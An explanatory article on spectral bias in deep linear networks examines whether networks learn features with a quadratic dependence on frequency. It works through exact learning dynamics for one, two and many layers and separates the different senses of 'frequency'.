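# Spectral bias in deep linear networks and the claim of a quadratic frequency bias

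## Deep linear networks and the three meanings of frequency

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn some patterns in their training data well before others. The order follows a spectrum, which ranks the patterns by frequency or by how much of the data's variation they carry. A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. For most networks, nobody can solve the equations of this process. But for deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies by a matrix, one can calculate exactly when the network learns each pattern, given suitable data and starting weights.

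Such calculations easily lead to a bolder claim, that neural networks have a *quadratic frequency bias*, meaning that their preference for a pattern changes with the square of its frequency. Suppose one feature of the data is ten times rarer than another. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer feature takes ten times as long to learn. If it is inversely proportional to the square of frequency, the rarer feature takes a hundred times as long, and training may well stop before the network has learned it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines the related question of why some traits of language models become more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward), so that developers can act on the pressures behind the harmful ones.

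The phrase "quadratic frequency bias" has no known source. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal writing on AI alignment, has a topic page on spectral bias, Morpheus's *Spectral Bias (ML)* (2024), but the page is a stub that links to three posts, none of which states a quadratic law. The claim is best treated as an inference that a reader could draw from several real results, and its meaning depends on which result the reader starts from.

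### A stack of matrices

A deep linear network with n layers computes

f(x) = Wₙ ··· W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, a list of numbers, and each W is a matrix of weights. An ordinary network also has an activation function between the layers, a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step the matrices multiply out to a single matrix W. If the middle layers are wide enough, the stack can therefore compute exactly what one layer can, and nothing else. (If they are narrow, it can compute less.)

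The usual measure of error for these networks is the squared loss, half the average squared distance between the target y and the output:

L = ½ · average of ‖y − Wx‖².

Theorists mostly study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. Each weight changes continuously, at a rate equal to minus the slope of L with respect to that weight. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, note that many results for gradient flow carry over to gradient descent with steps of ordinary size.

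Multiplying out the squared loss shows that the data affect the training of a deep linear network only through two covariance matrices. When every input averages to zero, the input covariance matrix holds the average of xᵢxⱼ for each pair of inputs, and the input-output covariance matrix holds the average of yᵢxⱼ for each output and input.

The singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pieces. Each piece picks out one input pattern and maps it to one output pattern, scaled by a number called the singular value. The input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output patterns. When the matrix is the input-output covariance matrix, the pieces are the *modes* of the learning problem, and the singular value of a mode is its input-output covariance, s.

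Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and let x₁ and x₂ be their readings, measured relative to the long-run average. The readings mostly rise and fall together, with a variance of 2.5 each and an average x₁x₂ of 1.5. The network must produce a heater setting that depends on the temperature the thermometers share and a fan speed that depends on the difference between them, so the problem has two modes.

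| | Shared temperature | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input pattern | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Input variance, λ | 4 | 1 |
| Target gain, w* | 0.5 | 3 |
| Input-output covariance, s = λw* | 2 | 3 |
| Loss removed by learning the mode, ½λ(w*)² | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The input variance λ is the mean squared size of the data along the mode's input pattern. The target gain w* is the factor by which the ideal linear solution multiplies that pattern. The shared temperature varies more, but the difference has the larger covariance with the output, so "the strongest pattern in the data" is ambiguous even with two inputs.

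Write u for the learned strength of a mode, the factor by which the network currently multiplies it. In the example the loss splits into one term per mode,

L = ½λ₁(w₁* − u₁)² + ½λ₂(w₂* − u₂)²,

and training amounts to moving each u from near zero to its w*. The split is this clean because the input patterns of the modes are also the directions along which the inputs vary independently. Real data need not oblige. One way to force the agreement is whitening, which rescales the inputs so that every direction has the same variance, but whitening also erases the differences in λ, which may be just what one wanted to study.

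### Why the stack trains differently

A stack of linear layers computes nothing that a single layer can't, but it trains differently. In a network with one input, one output and two layers with weights a and b, the overall weight is u = ab. The slope of the loss with respect to a has b as a factor, and the slope with respect to b has a as a factor, so when both weights are close to zero, both change slowly even if the error is large. With a = b = 0.01, u grows 5,000 times more slowly than the weight of a single layer with the same error. As the weights grow, each speeds up the other's growth.

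Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this the dynamical feedback principle. They argue in a position paper that it also explains a range of behaviour in nonlinear networks, including grokking, a late jump from memorising the training examples to generalising beyond them. Their argument supports using linear models as a guide, but it doesn't establish that any particular exponent also holds in a nonlinear network.

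The squared loss is convex in the single matrix W, so any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum. The loss stops being convex once W is a product of layers, as Cohen and Razin prove in two lines. When all weights are zero, every slope is zero, because each layer's slope has the other layers as factors. If the loss were convex, the all-zero network would therefore be optimal, which it rarely is. A network that starts near zero thus starts near a flat spot, and it leaves that spot at different times along different modes.

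The exact calculation is possible because gradient flow keeps certain quantities fixed. In the two-weight example, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. Cohen and Razin prove the matrix version, in which the difference between Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ and WⱼWⱼᵀ stays constant throughout training for each pair of neighbouring layers. When the weights start near zero, this difference is tiny, and it becomes even smaller relative to the weights as they grow. If it is exactly zero, as the theory assumes, neighbouring layers stay "balanced", with the same singular values, and one can follow the product of all the layers without tracking each one.

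### Three frequencies

A deep linear network's training depends on variances, covariances and starting weights, so frequency can matter only if the data ties it to one of these. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) prove a spectral bias in the matrix sense. When the hidden layers are wide enough, the weights of a deep linear network converge exponentially faster along the larger principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variance. They also observe the effect in nonlinear networks, most clearly early in training. Whether a high-variance direction is also frequent or smooth depends on the dataset.

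It is also three questions, since the literature uses "frequency" for three different things.

Occurrence frequency, p, is the share of training examples in which a feature appears. If 2 in every 100 bird photographs show a ring on the bird's leg, the ring has p = 0.02.

Spatial frequency, k, is how rapidly an input varies from pixel to pixel. In a photograph of a house, the slow brightening of the sky towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the brickwork has a high one. An image contains many spatial frequencies, and a Fourier transform separates them.

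Function frequency, also usually written k, is how rapidly the *output* of the learned function varies as its input changes. Suppose a network receives a compass direction θ and must predict a number. The target cos θ rises and falls once in a full turn and has function frequency 1, while cos 20θ has function frequency 20. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) use this sense in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, where they report that deep networks learn low-frequency functions faster, meaning functions that "vary globally without local fluctuations". Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, uses the term the same way for a shallow ReLU network whose inputs lie on a circle.

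Spatial frequency and function frequency are easy to confuse, and He, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* that researchers often do. Two artificial examples show the difference. Suppose a network measures the contrast of very fine stripes, and its output rises in a straight line as the stripes darken. The images have a high spatial frequency, but the function has a low frequency. Now suppose the inputs are plain grey squares, and the correct label flips twenty times as the shade goes from black to white. These images have the lowest possible spatial frequency, but the function has a high frequency.

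He and colleagues accept that networks learn low function frequencies first, but hold that the order for spatial frequencies depends on the dataset. They apply the singular value decomposition to a matrix whose rows are the average images of the classes, and the network first learns the spatial frequencies that dominate the resulting patterns. In natural images these are usually the low ones, so the two senses of frequency tend to give the same prediction, which is probably why people still confuse them. The predictions would diverge for a dataset whose classes differ mainly in fine texture.

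The posts under the LessWrong tag are also about function frequency, but they are hard to reconcile with any claim about deep linear networks. According to *resolving some neural network mysteries*, the bias is a property of activation functions, and networks with the usual ones fit low-frequency relationships sooner. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* describes the bias as largely an artefact of the activation function and adds that it holds for shallow and deep networks alike, so it cannot explain what depth contributes. Both posts cite experiments with a "hat" activation function that weakens or removes the bias, but they disagree on how this affects performance. The first reports much worse test accuracy, while the second reports equal or better performance on some image tasks.

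A deep linear network has no activation function, so its output is a linear function of its input, and no setting of the weights can turn θ into cos 20θ. The network can produce this wave only if cos 20θ is one of its inputs, and then the scaling of the inputs determines how fast the network learns it. Deep linear networks therefore cannot explain why learning time grows as k², the square of the frequency, in certain wide ReLU networks.

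### What might be quadratic

A bias towards *frequent* features would grow with p, perhaps as p², whereas a bias towards *low* spatial or function frequencies would shrink with k, perhaps as 1/k². In each case one still has to say which quantity grows or shrinks, and there are at least four candidates.

The most natural one is learning time, the training time until u reaches a fixed share of w*, such as half. A quadratic law would then mean that learning time is proportional to 1/p² or to k². This is the version with the practical consequences described at the start, and one can test it directly by timing how long a network takes to learn features of different frequencies.

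"Quadratic" could also describe the reduction in loss. Learning a mode completely reduces the loss by ½λ(w*)², which is quadratic in the target gain and linear in the variance. With whitened inputs of variance 1, s equals w* and the reduction becomes ½s². The benefit of learning a mode is then proportional to the square of its covariance with the output, but this does not imply that the learning time also scales with the square. In the thermometer example, learning the difference removes nine times as much loss as learning the shared temperature, although its covariance is only one and a half times as large.

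Another possibility is a penalty on the final solution. Many functions often fit the training data equally well, and theorists can sometimes describe the one gradient descent reaches as the one that minimizes some penalty. If the penalty is the mean squared slope, for instance, its value for a wave c·cos(kθ) is ½c²k², which grows with the square of the function frequency k when the amplitude is fixed. A law of this kind describes where training ends but not the order of events during training.

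Finally, the square may come from how a mode's growth rate depends on its own strength, u. For balanced layers, Cohen and Razin's equation for the product of all the layers implies that u grows at a rate proportional to u^(2 − 2/n) times the slope of the loss, where n is the number of layers. The factor u^(2 − 2/n) is constant with one layer, equals u with two, and approaches u² as the number of layers grows. Depth therefore does produce a square, but it is the square of what the network has already learned, which is not a frequency in any of the three senses. The data enter through the slope of the loss, which for a single mode is s − λu, where the covariance s and the variance λ both appear to the first power.

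## How one, two and many linear layers learn their strongest directions first

Each mode contributes ½λ(w* − u)² to the loss, and how fast gradient flow reduces this term depends on the number of weights whose product is u. Time t is measured in units of the inverse learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps of gradient descent.

### One layer

With a single layer, u is itself a weight. The slope of the loss with respect to u is −λ(w* − u). Since s = λw*, gradient flow gives

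du/dt = s − λu.

The rate is proportional to the distance still to go, as with a hot drink cooling to room temperature, and the solution is

u(t) = w* − (w* − u₀)e^(−λt).

From a start near zero, u reaches half of w* at t = (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. This time does not depend on the target gain w*, because a mode with a larger w* moves proportionally faster but has proportionally further to go. A single layer therefore learns its modes in order of input variance, whatever the outputs are.

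This assumes only a squared loss, which makes the slope a straight-line function of u, and gradient flow, which turns the slope into a rate of change. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) gives the matrix version of the solution, which holds for any starting weights and any pair of covariance matrices. The error along each principal component of the inputs shrinks at its own rate λ. The outputs determine where each component ends up but don't affect the rate.

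### Two layers

With two layers u = ab, and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − λab),

db/dt = a(s − λab).

By the product rule, u changes at the rate b·(da/dt) + a·(db/dt), which comes to (a² + b²)(s − λu). This isn't yet an equation in u alone, and here the small, balanced start comes in. Because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, weights that start near zero are nearly equal by the time they have grown. Setting a = b turns a² + b² into 2u, so

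du/dt = 2u(s − λu).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived and solved this equation for whitened inputs, where λ = 1. With λ left in, the solution is

u(t) = w* / (1 + (w*/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The curve is S-shaped. While u is far below its target it grows exponentially and doubles every 0.35/s units of time. From u₀ = 0.001 to half of a target of 1 takes about nine doublings, and for most of that time the loss hardly moves. Then u rises quickly and levels off at w*. It reaches half of w* at

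t = (1/2s)·ln(w*/u₀ − 1).

The main factor is now 1/s, rather than 1/λ as for a single layer. The target gain w* also appears inside the logarithm, where it slightly delays modes with a large gain. This delay matters less as u₀ shrinks, because ln(1/u₀) becomes much larger than the contribution from w*.

Real layers are matrices, and one pair of numbers a and b can describe a mode only if two further conditions hold. First, the input patterns of the modes must be the directions along which the inputs vary independently, as in the thermometer example. Second, the weights must carry each mode through the hidden layer along its own direction.

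Saxe and colleagues describe each mode by two lists of weights, one from its input pattern to the hidden units and one from the hidden units to its output pattern. A mode's two lists strengthen each other. When the lists of different modes overlap, the network produces one mode's output in response to another mode's input, and gradient descent pushes the lists apart. If the modes start on perpendicular hidden directions, the overlap stays at zero and every mode follows the equation for u exactly.

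Random starting weights do overlap, so Saxe and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. Starting from small random weights, they trained a two-layer network on 32 perpendicular input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. The learned strengths followed the predicted S-curves closely, though interaction between modes delayed them slightly. A network with tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) in its hidden layer followed similar curves on the same data, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement is likely to depend on the problem.

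Gidel and colleagues solved the two-layer equations with unequal input variances and measured how far three image collections depart from the alignment condition, on a scale where 0 is perfect alignment. The departure is 0.028 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 0.17 for a reduced-size version of ImageNet. A comparable measure of how far the same inputs are from being white is about 0.7 for all three. Alignment is therefore a much more realistic assumption than whitening, although the departure from alignment is about 25 times smaller than the departure from whiteness for MNIST and only four times smaller for ImageNet.

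Even a small misalignment may matter. Gidel and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity that grows as e^(ct²), where c is a constant, and small starting weights make the training time t long. To prove that the modes are still learned in sharp steps, they assume that the misalignment shrinks extremely fast as the starting weights shrink. For u₀ = 0.001, their formula would allow a misalignment of less than one part in a million. Training may well tolerate far more than the proof allows, but the theorem doesn't cover real images.

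### Many layers

For N layers, let every layer carry the mode with the same weight a, so that u = aᴺ. The slope for each layer has the other N − 1 weights as factors, which gives

da/dt = aᴺ⁻¹(s − λu).

Since u changes N·aᴺ⁻¹ times as fast as a, the rate for u is N·a²ᴺ⁻²(s − λu). Writing this in terms of u gives

du/dt = N·u^(2 − 2/N)·(s − λu).

Putting N = 1 or N = 2 recovers the two earlier equations. Saxe and colleagues obtained the general one for white inputs. (Their formula looks slightly different because they count layers of neurons, of which there is one more than there are layers of weights.)

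The factor N·u^(2 − 2/N) requires fewer assumptions than the rest of the equation. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that it governs the singular values of the product of all layers for any smooth enough loss, if training follows gradient flow from a balanced start. The squared loss and the alignment of the data matter only for the other factor, s − λu. Without alignment, the patterns rotate during training, and the rate involves the slope of the loss along the current patterns. Exact balance is also an idealisation, but Cohen and Razin note that such results can extend to small imbalances.

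From a small start, this equation puts the modes in order of s. Early on, λu is negligible beside s, so each mode grows at about N·s·u^(2 − 2/N), and if all modes start at the same u₀, the one with the largest s pulls ahead. For three or more layers, the time this early phase takes is approximately

t ≈ u₀^(−(1 − 2/N)) / ((N − 2)s).

The estimate depends on λ and w* only through their product s. With three layers and u₀ = 0.001, it is 10/s, and u is still tiny for most of that time.

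### Depth separates the modes but keeps the ratio of times

Suppose two modes both have target gain 1 and start at u₀ = 0.001, but have input variances of 1 and 0.25. Because both gains are 1, the covariances are also 1 and 0.25. The equations give the following.

| Layers | Time until the strong mode (λ = 1) is half learned | Time until the weak mode (λ = 0.25) is half learned | Strength of the weak mode when the strong one is half learned |
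| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 13.8 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 9.14 | 36.6 | 0.0022 |

In every row, the weak mode takes four times as long to learn as the strong one. With w* = 1, the right-hand side of the equation becomes λ·N·u^(2 − 2/N)(1 − u), so λ affects only how fast a mode moves along a fixed curve. For every N, the weak mode follows the same curve as the strong one at a quarter of the speed.

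Adding a second layer reduces the overlap between the two curves. With one layer, the weak mode reaches 10 per cent of its target at t = 0.42, long before the strong mode reaches 90 per cent at t = 2.30. The network learns both modes at the same time, but the weak one more slowly. With two layers, the strong mode reaches 90 per cent at t = 4.55 and the weak mode doesn't reach 10 per cent until t = 9.42, so the network has nearly finished learning the strong mode before it makes visible progress on the weak one.

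Arora and colleagues work out a case that explains the last column. In it, a network must fit a single measurement, and the driving forces on two modes differ by a constant ratio α. The same algebra applies to the early phase here, with α = 0.25. With two layers, the weak mode's growth factor is the strong mode's growth factor raised to the power α. So while the strong mode grows 500-fold, from 0.001 to 0.5, the weak one grows by a factor of about 4.7. With three or more layers, the early-phase formula limits the weak mode's growth however large the strong mode becomes. The weak mode stays below about 2.4 times its starting value for three layers, and below 1.33 times in the limit of many layers.

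Measuring the bias at a single moment in training will therefore overestimate it. When the strong mode is half learned, it is 3 times as strong as the weak mode in the one-layer network, about 90 times in the two-layer network and 230 times in the three-layer network. A fourfold difference in variance produces a fourfold difference in learning time, but because the modes grow along an S-curve, it can look like a quadratic or steeper preference at that moment, though the weak mode really is missing if training stops then.

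This can change the final solution as well as the route to it. Arora and colleagues study matrix completion, in which the network must fill in a large table from a few known entries. Many tables fit the known entries, and a network that learns modes one at a time may fit those entries before the weaker modes have grown. In experiments on random 100 × 100 tables built from only five or ten modes, networks with three and four layers recovered the missing entries much more accurately than two-layer networks when few entries were known. With enough known entries, all depths did well. Arora and colleagues also tracked the singular values at depths one, two and three, on a random table and on MovieLens film ratings, and saw the transition from slow to fast growth sharpen with depth.

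### Variance and covariance can give opposite orders

The two modes above had equal target gains, so the mode with the higher variance also had the higher covariance. In the thermometer problem, the mode with the higher variance has the lower covariance. The shared temperature has λ = 4 and s = 2, while the difference between the readings has λ = 1 and s = 3. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the modes are half learned after the following times.

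| Layers | Shared temperature | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4.46 | 3.14 |

A single layer learns the shared temperature first, by a factor of four, because it varies more. Adding a second layer reverses the order, because the difference has the larger covariance with the output. The margin is smaller than the ratio of covariances, 3 to 2, because the difference also has the larger target gain and so has more doublings to go through. With smaller starting weights the ratio of times approaches 3 to 2. (Large starting weights can undo the reversal, since a network whose weights hardly change behaves much more like a single layer.)

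As a general rule, one linear layer therefore learns high-variance modes first, but a deep stack does so only if the target gains are equal, or at least do not favour the low-variance modes too much. The simplest example is a linear autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its own input, so every target gain is 1 and s = λ. Gidel and colleagues point out that the data are also aligned automatically, because the input-output covariance matrix is the input covariance matrix. With a suitable initialization, the network learns the principal components of its data in decreasing order of variance, each in a time proportional to 1/λ up to the logarithmic factor.

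A mode with a larger s does not always reduce the loss more. Suppose one mode has λ = 4 and w* = 1, and another has λ = 1 and w* = 3. The first has s = 4, and learning it reduces the loss by 2. The second has s = 3, and learning it reduces the loss by 4.5. If its initial weights are small enough, a deep stack learns the first mode before the second, even though the second would reduce the loss more.

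Gidel and colleagues conclude that after a two-layer network learns k modes and before it learns the next, it has the best possible solution with only k modes. This is true for white inputs and for autoencoders, where ranking modes by covariance gives the same order as ranking them by how much loss they remove. It is false in the example just given, where the network has learned the first mode but the best one-mode solution uses the second.

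### Squares that look like a quadratic law

In the supplementary information to their 2019 paper on semantic learning, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli extend their equations to inputs with unequal variances and conclude that a linear autoencoder needs a time of order 1/λ² to learn a mode with variance λ. By that rule, a mode with a quarter of the variance would take sixteen times as long.

The quadratic bias comes from an algebra error. The matrix equation in the supplement is correct, and its entry for a single mode is (s − λu) times the weights of the other layers. The next line has λ(s − λu) instead of (s − λu). The extra λ makes the learning time 1/(sλ) instead of 1/s. For an autoencoder, where s = λ, this gives 1/λ² instead of 1/λ. The appendix to Saxe and colleagues' 2013 paper and the two-layer solution by Gidel and colleagues both omit the extra factor.

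The supplement applies its formula to an example in which a network receives the two side lengths of a rectangle and must output how much wider than tall it is. The output always has variance 1, so the network has to amplify the difference between the sides more when that difference varies less. If v is the variance of the difference, the target gain is 1/√v and the covariance is √v. The learning time is therefore proportional to 1/√v, not 1/v^(3/2) as the supplement states. Making v four times smaller doubles the learning time, whereas the supplement's formula would multiply it by eight. The supplement is still right that the task takes longer when the sides are so strongly correlated that their difference hardly varies.

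Another square appears in the limit of very many layers, where the equation approaches

du/dt = N·u²·(s − λu).

This is the square of the mode's current strength, not of any property of the data.

The solution of this limiting equation can mislead too. For white inputs, Saxe and colleagues find that the time for u to grow from u₀ to some later value u₁ is

t = (1/N)·[(1/s²)·ln(u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))) + (1/s)·(1/u₀ − 1/u₁)].

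The first term contains 1/s², but when u₀ is small the second term is far larger, because it contains 1/u₀ while the first depends on u₀ only logarithmically. With u₀ = 0.001 and covariances of 1 and 0.25, the times to reach half the target are 1,005/N and 4,056/N. Their ratio is 4.04, close to the covariance ratio of 4 and far below the 16 that 1/s² scaling would give.

Because of the 1/N in front, a very deep network would learn almost instantly if it could keep the same learning rate. But Saxe and colleagues estimate that the best learning rate for a deep network shrinks as 1/(N·s²), which cancels this advantage. The s² here again doesn't favor some modes over others, because all modes share one learning rate. The least stable mode limits that rate, and lowering it slows every mode by the same factor.

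To test these predictions about depth, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks on MNIST at fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices). Each hidden layer had 1,000 units, and each mode started at 0.001 on its own hidden direction. For each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold soonest. As predicted, the learning time rose with depth at first and then levelled off, and the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/N. The extra delay in very deep networks is finite but inversely proportional to u₀, so it can be long when u₀ is small.

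This experiment measured how quickly the total error fell, not how quickly each mode was learned. It supports the account of depth and learning rates, but it doesn't test whether a mode's learning time is proportional to 1/s. The simulation with 32 input patterns is better evidence for that, because Saxe and colleagues followed individual modes in it.

### Steps of finite size

Everything so far describes gradient flow, but computers train networks in discrete steps. The usual guarantees that small enough steps follow the flow closely only cover a fixed length of training. Here the training time grows without limit as the starting weights shrink, so for any given step size, if the starting weights are small enough, the guarantee stops applying before the network has learned anything.

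Gidel and colleagues close this gap for two layers. They first make "one mode at a time" precise for gradient flow. Suppose each of the two layers starts with weight e^(−δ) on every mode, so a larger δ means smaller initial weights. Learning time grows in proportion to δ, so they measure time in multiples of δ. In these units, each mode's S-curve turns into a step as δ grows, with the learned strength equal to zero before time 1/s and w* after it. These steps do not appear with a single layer.

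Gidel and colleagues then prove the same for gradient descent with a fixed step size η, assuming perfect alignment. No formula is known for u after a given number of steps, so they study 1/u instead. Under gradient flow, the distance between 1/u and its final value 1/w* shrinks exponentially at a constant rate. Under gradient descent it shrinks at nearly that rate, so they can bound u between two S-curves whose speeds differ from the gradient-flow speed by terms in η². A mode with covariance s then takes about 1/(ηs) steps to learn, again measured in multiples of δ.

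The result requires a step size η below 1/(2s), where s is the largest covariance. The step size must also be small compared with the gaps between neighbouring covariances. Otherwise the two bounding curves for one mode overlap with those for the next, and the proof doesn't establish which mode is learned first. For covariances of 1 and 0.25, any η below 0.5 is small enough, but for covariances of 1 and 0.99, η must be below about 0.005. The theorem doesn't cover much of ordinary practice, including training on random batches and networks with more than two layers.

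As a check, Gidel and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder on 1,000 artificial examples. Each example had 20 inputs, generated from five underlying sources of different variance plus slight noise. The size of the two-layer network's overall matrix increased in steps, one for each component, while the size of the one-layer model's matrix increased smoothly.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

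The best-known application of these equations is in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), where Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli ask why children tend to distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish. Their model is a two-layer linear network that takes an item as input and outputs the item's properties. In the smallest example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the properties include moving, flying, swimming, having bark and having petals.

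The inputs are assumed to be white, so all the variances are equal and only the covariances determine the learning order. One mode covers what all four items have in common, the next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. Saxe and colleagues simulated a version with one property common to all items, one for each pair and one for each single item. Its covariances are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, or about 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants in roughly 60 per cent of the time it takes to tell a canary from a salmon. The animal-plant distinction has a larger covariance because it helps to predict properties of all four items, while the canary-salmon distinction helps with only two.

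With white inputs, a one-layer network would learn all four modes at the same pace and show no such progression. The second layer also produces a characteristic mistake during training. A salmon can't fly, and the fully trained network predicts zero for that property by summing contributions from the modes. If the target value for a canary's flying is 1, the common mode contributes ¼ to the prediction for the salmon, the animal-plant mode another ¼, and the canary-salmon mode −½. The network learns the first two modes before the third, so its prediction that a salmon can fly climbs towards ½ and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this with false beliefs that young children form without ever encountering evidence for them, such as that worms have bones. In a one-layer network starting from zero, the contributions grow at the same pace and cancel throughout training.

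To go beyond toy examples, Saxe and colleagues generate items from a branching tree that imitates evolution. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along each branch, so items on nearby branches have similar properties. The modes correspond to the forks of the tree, and modes for forks nearer the root have larger covariances.

In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction grows as the square root of the number of branches at its level of the tree, apart from a factor that depends on how much similarity that level adds. If one level has a hundred times as many branches as another, each of its distinctions concerns about a hundredth as many items and takes about ten times as long to learn. It would take ten thousand times as long if learning time followed the inverse square of the share of items concerned. The square-root scaling depends on every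 item appearing equally often and having its own input.

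## Common and rare features, and whether the preference is quadratic

In the tree model every item appears equally often, so it leaves out the simplest way for a feature to be common. Suppose a feature has the value m in a share p of the examples and 0 in the rest. Its mean square, which plays the role of λ in the learning equations, is pm². If the ideal output is always w* times the feature, then s = pm²w*, and a two-layer network that starts near zero has half learned the feature at

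t = ln(w*/u₀ − 1) / (2pm²w*).

The learning time is inversely proportional to the occurrence frequency p, because the loss is an average over examples and a feature that appears in half as many examples contributes half as much to the slope of the loss. With m = 1, w* = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the network needs 17.3 units of time to learn a feature with p = 0.2 and 34.5 for one with p = 0.1. The learning time of a single-layer network depends on p in the same way.

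The formula's quadratic dependence is on the amplitude m. A feature half as large takes four times as long to learn, so a feature that is four times rarer than another but twice as large takes the same time. This holds only if the target gain is fixed. If the output must instead be 1 whenever the feature is present, whatever its amplitude, then w* = 1/m and s = pm, and the learning time is proportional to 1/(pm), apart from the logarithm.

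All this assumes that each feature is a separate mode, with an output pattern perpendicular to the others. Features that never occur together automatically meet this condition on the input side, because their average product is zero. Features that occur independently with frequencies p₁ and p₂ don't, because their average product is p₁p₂m₁m₂. Subtracting each feature's mean removes this overlap and changes λ from pm² to p(1 − p)m². The variances for p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 are 0.09m² and 0.16m², so the rarer feature takes 1.8 times as long to learn instead of twice as long. After centring, a feature present in 90 per cent of examples is as slow to learn as one present in 10 per cent.

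### Two small updates multiplied together

One might argue that depth must make the preference quadratic, because each layer's update is proportional to s and the output depends on the product of the layers. The change in the output would then be proportional to s², and hence to p².

To check this, start both weights of a two-layer network at √u₀ and take one gradient step of size η. While u is far below its target, the step multiplies each weight by 1 + ηs, and the product becomes

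u₀(1 + ηs)² = u₀(1 + 2ηs + η²s²).

There is a term quadratic in s, but there is also a linear term, which is larger whenever ηs is below 2. The linear term comes from multiplying each layer's update by the other layer's starting weight, and the argument omits it.

Over many small steps the growth compounds, and gradient flow gives

u = u₀e^(2st) = u₀(1 + 2st + 2s²t² + …).

In the expansion of the exponential, the quadratic term equals the linear one at st = 1, but by then the later terms already make up a third of the total. A feature that starts at u₀ = 0.001 and has a target of 1 is half learned at st = 3.45, when the first three terms together make up about 3 per cent of the exponential.

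With s = 0.2 for the common feature and s = 0.1 for the rare one, the network early in training has gained e^(0.2t) + 1 times as much on the common feature as on the rare one. This ratio starts at 2 and passes 4 at t = 5.5. A measurement at that moment would suggest a quadratic law, although the network has learned less than 1 per cent of either feature.

A clean square does survive in one measurement. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what a single gradient step does to the hidden layers of a very wide network with one output. They track each layer's feature kernel, a table of how similar the layer's responses to each pair of training examples are. At the start this table matches the similarities between the raw inputs. The step then adds, for examples x and x′, a similarity proportional to

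η²(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²)(c·x)(c·x′),

where ℓ is the number of the layer and c lists the covariance of each input with the output. Because c appears twice, two examples that share a feature with p = 0.2 gain four times as much similarity as two that share one with p = 0.1, if the features never occur together and are otherwise alike. There is no linear term here, because in an infinitely wide network with random weights the change in a layer's response is perpendicular to the response it already had. The step also changes deeper layers more. The sum of squares is 1 for the first layer, 5 for the second and 14 for the third.

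This quadratic preference doesn't change the balance between common and rare features in the predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin compare predictions from the features before and after the step, using kernel ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The new predictions are the old ones multiplied by the same constant for every input. Without the penalty, the constant is 1, so the predictions don't change. With it, the rescaling can improve predictions on new data if the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target.

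### A quadratic gain with a linear delay

The loss behaves differently when the network must reproduce the frequencies themselves. A co-occurrence table lists how often each pair of words appears together, as a share of all pairs. Suppose ten kitchen words account for 20 per cent of the pairs and ten sailing words for 10 per cent, spread evenly within each group, and no pair mixes the two groups. The kitchen block then has a singular value of 0.02 and the sailing block 0.01.

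If a two-layer network fits this table as a product of two matrices, its loss for each group is ½(s − u)², as Saxe and colleagues found for white inputs. Learning the kitchen words therefore reduces the loss by four times as much as learning the sailing words, but the sailing words take only about twice as long to learn.

The maximum slope of the loss curve scales with s³. For the equation du/dt = 2u(s − u), the loss falls fastest when u = s/3, at a rate of 8s³/27. Doubling the frequency therefore makes the drop in loss about twice as early, four times as large and eight times as steep. One could infer a linear, quadratic or cubic law from the same curve, depending on which of these properties one measured.

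For ordinary features with a fixed target gain, each power of p in the loss is one lower. The loss drops by ½pm²w*², which is linear in p, and its steepest slope is proportional to p². Learning speed is therefore quadratic in p if it is measured by that slope rather than by when the drop occurs.

Saxe and colleagues show that when the network has too few hidden units to learn everything, the only stable outcome is for it to keep the modes with the largest s. Ranking modes by s² gives the same order, so the larger gain from common patterns doesn't change which modes the network drops.

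In their 2019 paper, Saxe and colleagues also derive a squared relation for the trained network. If the network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, as it approximately does when trained from small random weights, the matrix of similarities between its outputs is the square of the matrix of similarities between its hidden responses. In the word example, the kitchen group is twice as strong as the sailing group in the hidden similarities and four times as strong in the output similarities. The relation need not hold after training from large random weights. It also gives no information about learning times, because any network that reproduces the table has the same output similarities, whatever order it learned the groups in.

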